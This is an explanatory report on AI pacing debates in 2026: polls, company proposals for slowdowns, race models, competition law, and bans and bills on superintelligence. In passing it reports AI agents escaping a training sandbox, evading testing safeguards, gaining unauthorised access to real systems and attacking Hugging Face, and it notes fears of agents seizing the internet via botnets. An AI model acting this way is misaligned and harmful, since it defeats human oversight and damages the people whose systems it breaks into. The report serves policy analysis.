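| AP-NORC, September | AI's development in the US | 64% | 27% | 8% | Not reported |

The share of people who answered "too fast" hardly varies between polls. The share content with the current pace is lowest in the Pew poll, which also recorded people who were not sure, so some of the people counted as content in other polls may have been unsure.

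Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say AI is developing too fast, but the size of the gap varies by poll. In September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said so in an AP-NORC poll. YouGov (2026) had found a much smaller gap around the start of June, 71% to 66%.

People who think AI is moving too fast may want anything from a new safety test to a complete halt. A September 2026 CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it, even though most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten consider it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half give the same priority to technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

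A ban on superintelligence gets much more support when it has conditions. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters in February and found that 69% supported the ban in the institute's own Statement on Superintelligence, while 9% disagreed. That ban could be lifted with scientific agreement and public support. The question mentioned safety but none of the downsides of waiting, and even someone eager for superintelligence could agree if they expected scientists to make it safe soon. The wording probably doesn't explain all of the 60-point margin, but the poll doesn't show how many people would still support the ban if it delayed a cure for cancer.

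Another question in the same poll is less informative because one of its answers bundled several issues. Voters chose between two visions of AI, one of which was fast progress without heavy rules. The other, which 80% preferred, combined human control with protection for children, strong privacy rights and accountable companies. A parent who cared only about child safety had good reason to choose the second, whatever they thought of superintelligence.

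Different groups can respond differently to the same statement. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that when students at Harvard asked 273 undergraduates about the same statement in 2024, about 40% agreed.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The institute's poll tested principles from a declaration it was about to publish with an unusually broad American coalition. Hardin (2026) describes in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* how the coalition's members drafted the text at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The supporting organisations include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national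 security adviser, also endorsed it, as did AI researchers including Bengio and Russell.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) contains 33 principles, a few of which would limit development. One repeats the conditional ban on superintelligence. Another, headed "No Reckless Architectures", rules out AI systems designed so they can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. In the poll, 76% of voters agreed with this principle. A third principle would require independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that people may not be able to control, and would let the reviewers prohibit it.

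The second of these is narrower than the Beijing red line on replication. If a coding model learned to copy itself without being designed to, it would cross the Beijing red line, but its developer could argue that it complied with the declaration.

Most of the other principles cover matters such as monopolies, addictive chatbots, labels for AI-generated content and criminal penalties for executives. The signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the list, so a teachers' union might have joined mainly to protect children, and a church group to protect families. One supporter, the Project Liberty Institute, said that some provisions on liability and competition need more work. The coalition is good evidence that people of different political parties worry about AI, but weaker evidence that all its members would support a law against self-improving AI.

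### What can a signature count establish?

A long list of signatures shows that many people were willing to sign a text publicly, but not how many others saw it and declined. O'Donovan and colleagues identified 165,226 authors of AI papers published over about four years, so even 10,000 signatures from that group would represent only 6% of it. The other 94% might agree, disagree or never have heard of the appeal. Adding up the totals of different appeals would count some people more than once, because Bengio, Russell, Bannon and others have signed several. Self-selection also affects surveys, though less severely, since people who care about a subject are more likely to reply.

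Signatures are most informative when the signatories have something to lose. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. These employees know the technology well, and a slowdown could reduce the value of their shares. But they asked the US government only to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, so an employee who opposed any slowdown now could still have signed.

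## Why do companies that call for restraint keep building?

In September 2026, two months after employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, their chief executives also called for restraint. The companies kept building more capable models anyway. They usually say that a company that slows down alone loses its lead to a rival and makes nobody safer. That is true only under some conditions, and it leaves out the pressure from investors.

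### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's chief executive started the exchange on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. He also feared that more capable agents would repeat the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

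Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous agents. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
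2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The third step could start with a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Amodei considers this the most feasible global agreement, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Shared testing before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still.

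On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for American legislation, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese news report. Developers would assess the risks before each new training run or internal deployment. Government bodies or authorised outsiders would test frontier models, and the government could stop the training or use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would have to let the evaluators in. A waiting period would slow self-improvement. Finally, a developer would have to stop training and deploying a model if its safeguards fell short of the standard for the model's capabilities. This last principle is a conditional ban on development, and unlike Anthropic's own policy, it would apply regardless of what rivals did.

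The waiting period would initially last 60 to 90 days. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, however fast the AI worked. But older models could keep doing research during the wait, and a company might split one large improvement into several that each looked minor.

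### Do the companies agree on a limit?

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the other leading companies responded within hours. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right", although he had not joined the industry's earlier calls to slow down. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to follow Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed in the right direction but that the details needed work.

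The companies were already talking to each other. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had told OpenAI's staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. A few days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been working together on safety for several weeks. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) mentions no limit on development among the results of that work.

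By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to share measurements but had not agreed on a limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed perplexity as a common measure on 22 November. Perplexity, measured after pre-training but before reinforcement learning, shows how poorly a model predicts unseen text. InfoQ reports that its logarithm fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for later models. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token rose from about 37% to at least 45%. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the logarithm had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

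Pachocki wants each developer to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

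Anthropic's chief science officer replied by publishing the company's own curve. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists several drawbacks to using this measure as a limit, including that it ignores reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 performed about equally on the measure, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their overall capability scores as 127 and 149. Companies could respond to a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

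A company could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They still think a limit would be better than nothing, and useful alongside other measures. *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 8 December that the two companies disagreed about how to measure progress and when to slow down.

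### What have they slowed?

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. By 11 September it had nevertheless launched a new model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet its safety requirements.

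Anthropic has postponed its next major training run by at least six weeks. It has moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to safety and security work, and plans to move more than 100 others. Besides pausing public releases, it has delayed the full internal use of one frontier model. As a trial of the waiting period, it will wait 14 days after training ends before using a new frontier model for research on improving future models, though it may use the model for safety research during that time.

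These delays are fairly small. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of improvement had roughly doubled. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a company moving at twice its old pace would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as before (46 ÷ 52 × 2). The 14-day wait would hardly affect a company that takes six months to produce each generation, but it would matter a lot if AI reduced that time to a week. In Berkowitz's account, neither Musk nor Hassabis announced a delay when they endorsed Amodei's essay.

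### Why not stop?

The companies believe they should keep building for reasons other than fear of their rivals. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes human empowerment as "both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to place limits" on superintelligence. Altman and Brockman expect AI to help find treatments for diseases and defend against cyberattacks. They also think competition prevents concentration of power.

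Amodei's reason is a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top". A careful company attracts talented people, and its rivals then copy its safety practices to compete for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. The strategy works better for a company in the lead, but Amodei admits staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

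The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the strategy's harms outweigh its benefits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that it draws rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even Anthropic's safety practices are still woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes that a company can influence others from second place, though less powerfully. That weakens the argument for staying in front, unless a less careful company would take the lead instead.

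*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic says that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. This is an argument against one company pausing on its own, but whether it also justifies continuing to build depends on what the company expects its rivals to do.

### A game for two developers

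Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, where neither side wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. A simple game shows when an assurance would be enough. Two developers each choose whether to build a dangerous system or hold back. The payoffs are invented, and they combine everything a developer cares about, including profit and safety.

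| One developer's choice | Its payoff if the rival holds back | Its payoff if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Build | 3 | 1 |

Suppose a developer thinks its rival is 70% likely to hold back. Holding back is then worth 2.8 on average (0.7 × 4), and building is worth 2.4 (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1). If the chance is only 30%, holding back is worth 1.2 and building 1.6. The two choices are equal at 50%, so holding back is the better choice when the developer thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

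Now suppose the developer who builds alone captures most of the market and gets 5 instead of 3. If its rival holds back, a developer gets 5 by building and 4 by holding back. If its rival builds, it gets 1 by building and nothing by holding back. Each developer therefore does better by building, whatever it expects the other to do, so both build and get 1, when they could each have had 4 by holding back.

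Only this second version is a true prisoner's dilemma. Martin's description fits the first version better, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would build even if certain that its rival would not. Better communication and inspections could be enough in the first version, but in the second the companies also need a way to make cheating less profitable.

A penalty of 2 on a developer that builds alone reduces its payoff from 5 to 3, which restores the first game. If inspectors caught only half of the cheats, the penalty would have to be 4 to have the same average effect. Even with this penalty, each developer is better off building if it expects the other to build. A law that penalized every builder by 2 would solve this problem too, because building would yield 3 if the rival held back and −1 if the rival also built, so holding back would always be better. This is a good argument for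 Amodei's view that companies cannot solve the problem without legislation, although real penalties would have to be very large to matter to companies of this size.

### What happens with more rivals?

Real AI companies have more than one rival and can choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each team has a level of skill and chooses how cautious to be. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus caution finishes first. The winner's level of caution is also the chance that its AI is safe.

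Suppose two teams think that losing to the other would be as bad as a disaster, and both know that one team is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a caution of 0.5, the other team can win with anything below 0.3, and it would rather have nearly a 30% chance of winning safely than be certain to lose. The leader can therefore choose a caution of at most 0.2 to be sure of winning, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

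More teams can make this worse, because the runner-up is then likely to be closer behind. Knowing more about each other's progress can also make it worse, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that dropping a few precautions would put it ahead. Publishing perplexity figures could have this effect. Pachocki acknowledged that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

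Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield were more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), and looked for ways to change the incentives that make companies neglect safety. Cooperation is easier when companies trust one another, gain more by cooperating, lose little if a rival cheats, gain little by cheating, and all suffer if nobody cooperates. In the first game above, if the payoff for holding back alone rose from 0 to 1, restraint would be at least as good as building, whatever the rival did. A government might raise that payoff by favouring careful companies when it awards contracts.

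Askell and her colleagues also recommended opening more of AI development to oversight. This seems to conflict with the 2013 model's finding about information, but the teams in that model cannot make agreements, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how much caution to give up. Companies that had agreed on a limit could use the same information to reassure one another. Sharing progress data is therefore more useful, and less risky, if an agreement soon follows.

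### Investors and spending

A company can want to slow down but be unable to afford it. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell in the week after their leaders called for restraint. He also cites a projection that spending on AI equipment and buildings will be up to 2.5% of US economic output next year, so a slowdown could hurt people who own no AI shares.

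Long-term contracts for computing can add to this pressure by requiring a company to grow quickly. Suppose a company has agreed to buy computing worth ten times its current annual revenue over the next five years. Even if it spent all its revenue on computing, that revenue would have to average twice today's level to cover the bill.

A company with such spending commitments could use the computers to serve more customers with its existing models instead of developing more powerful ones. That would work if rivals slowed down too. If they didn't, many customers would probably leave for a better model, and the company would still have to pay for the computing. The commitments therefore increase the loss from holding back alone, which makes the 0 in the game more realistic.

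OpenAI decided in September not to go public in 2026, and Altman said it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic went ahead with its plans to go public.

### Would a pause be a cartel?

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers then pay more or get worse products. A private agreement to delay better AI models could look like a cartel, and good intentions might not be a legal defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had stopped its members from competing on price, rejecting its argument that low bids would lead to unsafe work. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

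Altman said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption from competition law before addressing safety. Lehane compared the companies' cooperation to that of airlines, which have worked together on safety for decades. Amodei thinks some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. These positions are compatible, because sharing the results of safety tests carries much less legal risk than agreeing when to release a model or how capable it may be.

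A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, reportedly added to a defence act, would create a limited exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. According to Kitson, the bill would help companies warn one another but would not cover an agreement to slow down.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the research centre GovAI, proposes that when one developer's model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, other developers also pause related work. The paper sets out four versions and names competition law as a particular obstacle:

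| Version | Why would developers pause? | Likely risk under competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Lower, if each decides alone |
| Collective agreement | They have promised one another | High |
| Shared auditor | They have agreed to obey the auditor's tests | High |
| Legal requirement | The law orders it | Low |

The risks in the last column follow from the general rule against agreements between rivals, and a court could judge a particular scheme differently. Pachocki's proposal that developers individually adopt common limits resembles the voluntary version. It would be legally safer but weaker, because a company could drop its limit without breaking a promise to anyone. The companies could also jointly ask for a law, which American competition law generally allows. A law would also bind companies that did not want to take part.

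### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement among American companies would still leave out China, and Berkowitz observes that no comparable call for restraint followed there. Amodei accepts that this limits how much democracies can slow down. He argues that if they slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them and endanger national security.

The room for delay depends on the size of the lead. If the best Chinese model is three months behind the best American one, then by Amodei's own standard a six-week delay would use up about half of the lead, and a 90-day delay nearly all of it.

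The real room for delay would probably be somewhat larger. A 90-day waiting period would set a company back by less than 90 days, because people and older models would continue its research. Leading companies also have unreleased models, which a comparison of public models leaves out. Followers that rely on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may also slow down when the leaders do. Amodei wants to prevent distillation and tighten export controls on advanced chips, which could lengthen the lead.

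Even with a lead of a few months, American companies that refused to build a dangerous system might delay it only briefly if an outside developer kept up its pace. An American agreement could allow time for safety research and negotiations, but it could not by itself prevent the system from being built.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, even though the group's preferred plan puts international coordination first. An American law would at least settle the competition between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which are one another's closest rivals.

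### Do these calls serve the companies that make them?

Some critics think the leading companies call for restraint to protect their lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which already follows many of the practices it wants the law to require. Karpf believes that Amodei's fears are genuine but notes that they did not lead him to delay the company's stock market launch. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know their call for restraint was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by companies to shape regulation in their own favour.

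Amodei replies that Anthropic supports rules that fall only or disproportionately on frontier companies, and that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In his November essay he also opposed two things that a company seeking protection might want: a ban on state safety laws stricter than the federal ones, and immunity from liability for harm just because a company had obeyed the new rules.

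Sacks' most specific evidence is a draft law that he says Anthropic circulated in Congress. The draft defines a frontier model as one trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Sacks estimates that today's leading models use about 10^27, a hundred times as much, and notes that California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. Because the draft also counts post-training compute, he thinks a small company that adapted an existing open-weight model might have to pay for audits and host evaluators. If his account of the draft is accurate, this is a good objection to the threshold, and a higher threshold would largely address it.

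The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. It applies to models that advance the frontier, so it would hold back Anthropic and OpenAI more than a company trying to catch up. A leading company that only wanted to protect its position would prefer a rule with high fixed costs, which it could pay more easily than a start-up. The proposals therefore affect competition differently, and a company's motives are a poor guide to whether a particular rule would work.

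Karpf's objection to the embedded evaluators would apply even if Amodei's motives were good. Banks admit outside supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who depend on Anthropic's permission, and who could earn several times as much by joining its staff, may hesitate to criticise it. Amodei's November proposal would partly address this by making access compulsory, but evaluators would also need reliable funding from someone other than the companies they inspect.

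## What have governments agreed or refused to prohibit?

So far, governments have mostly banned particular uses of AI. European law has the most detailed list of bans, and it applies when someone sells or uses a system rather than when a company builds one. The United States and China have agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which also restricts a use of AI. Amodei's November principles would let a government stop a company from training a dangerous model.

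### What does European law ban?

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits practices that lawmakers considered unacceptable. These practices concern manipulation, exploitation, social control and surveillance, and by their nature violate fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The table summarises the list as amended in July 2026, based on *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

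| Prohibited practice | Main condition or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | It must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to |
| Exploiting someone's age, disability or social situation | It must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour | The score must lead to unfair treatment or treatment in an unrelated setting |
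| Predicting that someone will commit a crime | The ban covers predictions that rest only on profiling or personality |
| Collecting faces from the internet or CCTV for recognition databases | The ban covers untargeted collection |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety purposes |
| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexuality from biometric data | Labelling lawfully acquired data |
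| Identifying people live in public for law enforcement | Searches for victims and missing people, urgent threats to life, terrorism and serious crimes |
| Making realistic intimate images of an identifiable person | The person's explicit consent |
| Making child sexual abuse material | Legal defences, such as for criminal investigations |

Under the EU's AI Act, the same software can be legal in one setting and illegal in another. An employer may not use AI to judge from employees' faces whether they are bored. A shop may use similar software on its customers, but the Act classes this as high-risk, so the shop must meet extra requirements and inform the people it scans.

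The July amendment added the last two bans because of "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. The bans took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), says that the prohibition "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or alter images.

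A provider breaks the new rules if it intends its system to make the prohibited material. Even without that intent, it breaks them if people can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain the material without significant technical changes and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A general image generator could break the rules in this second way. To comply, its developer could clean the training data, train the model to refuse, or filter its output. These measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably work, and the developer must respond when people get around them.

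Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €700 million.

Lawmakers could write a similar rule for more dangerous abilities, such as one that forbids selling a model that foreseeably helps people make biological weapons unless its safeguards demonstrably prevent this. They would not have to define a forbidden level of intelligence, but developers could still build and test the model.

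The Commission reviews the prohibitions every year, although only new legislation can change them. It considers a new ban only if a practice undermines EU values or rights, the existing list doesn't cover it, and other EU laws leave a gap. In the first review, published in May 2026, most of the national governments that took part saw no need for more bans. They had little experience of the existing bans, which had applied only since February 2025 and which authorities could not enforce until August 2026.

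One government suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could damage critical infrastructure. The European Commission thought other EU laws seemed to cover the danger, but marked the idea for further monitoring. The proposed wording might not have covered OpenAI's agents, because OpenAI intended them for testing, not attacks. The review relied on consultations from mid-2025 and incidents up to May 2025, so it provides little evidence of what European governments would want after the events of 2026.

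### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the White House's account, they also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The statement is a political understanding rather than a treaty, and it covers only one decision. Either country could still build AI that detects missile launches, selects targets or recommends a response. The statement does not define human control, so giving an officer 30 seconds to approve a machine's recommendation might count. It also does not provide for inspections.

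The understanding shows that the two governments can agree on a limit despite their rivalry. But they probably gave up little by agreeing to it, because neither leader had much to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war. A limit on frontier AI would be harder to agree on, since both countries want the economic and military advantages of more capable models.

### What does the Call for Control ask for?

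A much larger group of governments took a joint position on frontier AI on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland, lists the president of the European Commission and leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Norway, Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The Dutch government's version listed 21 countries by the next day, and the statement remained open to others. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

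The signatories refer to AI systems that got around testing safeguards and gained access to real-world systems without permission. They make three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for the evaluators to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
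3. UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The third request comes closest to a red line, but it doesn't prohibit anything. Suppose the institution set the threshold at a model's ability to break unaided into well-defended computer systems, and a company reported that its new model had passed it. The institution would call a meeting, and the states would have to negotiate a response. Meanwhile, the company could continue training the model unless its government intervened. Under a prohibition, states would have agreed on the response in advance, and the company would have to stop without waiting for a meeting.

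A duty to meet is more flexible than a ban, which is useful if the threshold turns out to be badly chosen. It is also easier for governments to agree to, because they don't have to give anything up beforehand. But arranging a meeting takes time, and the harm can happen first. When OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it was already too late for an emergency meeting to prevent the damage.

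The call also declares that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. Taken literally, this would rule out any system people could not control, but the signatories did not specify how a developer should demonstrate control or what should happen if it failed. Most of them also have little direct power over the leading developers, which are based mainly in the United States and China. They could still restrict access to their own markets, as the Beijing scientists had proposed, and the European Union already has the legal powers to do so.

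### The week at the United Nations

The call appeared on the Monday of a week when AI dominated the UN General Assembly. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that the UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that day that safeguards were "unravelling", following the attack on Hugging Face. On Tuesday the Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address to world leaders, and the presidents of France and Finland pressed for stronger controls.

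President Trump took the opposite position that day. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described its development as a race. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said, adding that the United States was leading China "by a lot". A week later he signed the White House Accord with six companies. The accord relies on the companies to police themselves.

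On Wednesday, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These requests were similar to those in the Call for Control. Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, wanted countries to go further by licensing systems before development as well as before release, and by halting work on recursive self-improvement.

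The United Nations has a forum where every country can discuss AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its first session was due in Geneva in July 2026, and its second is due in New York in May 2027. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines had hoped to refine their proposals at the Geneva session. The UN's proposed themes for the dialogue include safe and trustworthy AI, human oversight and access for developing countries, but not prohibited systems. A forum that gives every state a say is useful for building support, but it is slow to agree on a ban.

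On 23 November Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

Britain intends to seek an agreement through the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the group in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. Like the Paris Call three weeks earlier, the proposal does not name any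 system to be prohibited. The G20 works by consensus, so a compact that prohibited one would need the agreement of Trump, who rejected international control in September.

### Two bills against superintelligence

Two days after the Call for Control, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid anyone in the United States to build superintelligence. Unlike the prohibition in the Future of Life Institute's statement, this one would be permanent. Congress would have to change the law to lift it, even if scientists agreed that a system was safe.

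The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's proposed ban changed before the bill reached Congress. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the proposal, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill as introduced covers AI that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A model that equals people at 60 of 100 tasks and beats them at another 30 would probably meet the first definition but not the second. Either result would also depend on whether the model was compared with an average person or an expert.

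A system would also count as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This criterion addresses the danger more directly than a comparison of skills. But nobody could safely run a full test of that ability, so authorities would have to infer it from weaker evidence.

The bill therefore also covers warning signs, which it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". They include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call reports that Casar presented this part of the bill as a ban on systems with such characteristics. The list resembles the Beijing red lines, but a ban on any capacity to deceive would be much broader than the Beijing line on consistent deception. It could cover many existing chatbots, which can bluff in a game if a user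 asks them to.

A separate provision would pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same threshold as in the draft law that David Sacks criticised. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department, and would have to submit their plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public.

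The condition for ending the pause gives politicians considerable power over its length. Opponents of AI could prolong it by refusing to fund the department, while a president who disliked the law could hurry through weak rules. A deadline for the rules would reduce the risk of delay but make hurried, weak rules more likely.

People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The new department would also supervise removing dangerous capabilities and destroying any superintelligence. The sponsors argue in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) that the bill would hold Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to their past promises to stop. This argument is only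 partly fair, because those promises depended on whether safeguards were adequate, whereas the ban on superintelligence would apply however good the safeguards were.

Several employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. But Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach". If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

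In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a similar bill, drafted by ControlAI. It would create criminal offences for developing superintelligence and require the government to seek a global ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill defines the forbidden systems as those able to endanger national security by overcoming or evading human authorities. An AI system that could disable the government's computer networks might qualify even if it was poor at most other tasks. Bills introduced by individual members without government backing very rarely become law, and the British government opposes a ban.

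### Stopping a model under existing law

Some campaigners want the courts to act without waiting for new legislation. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

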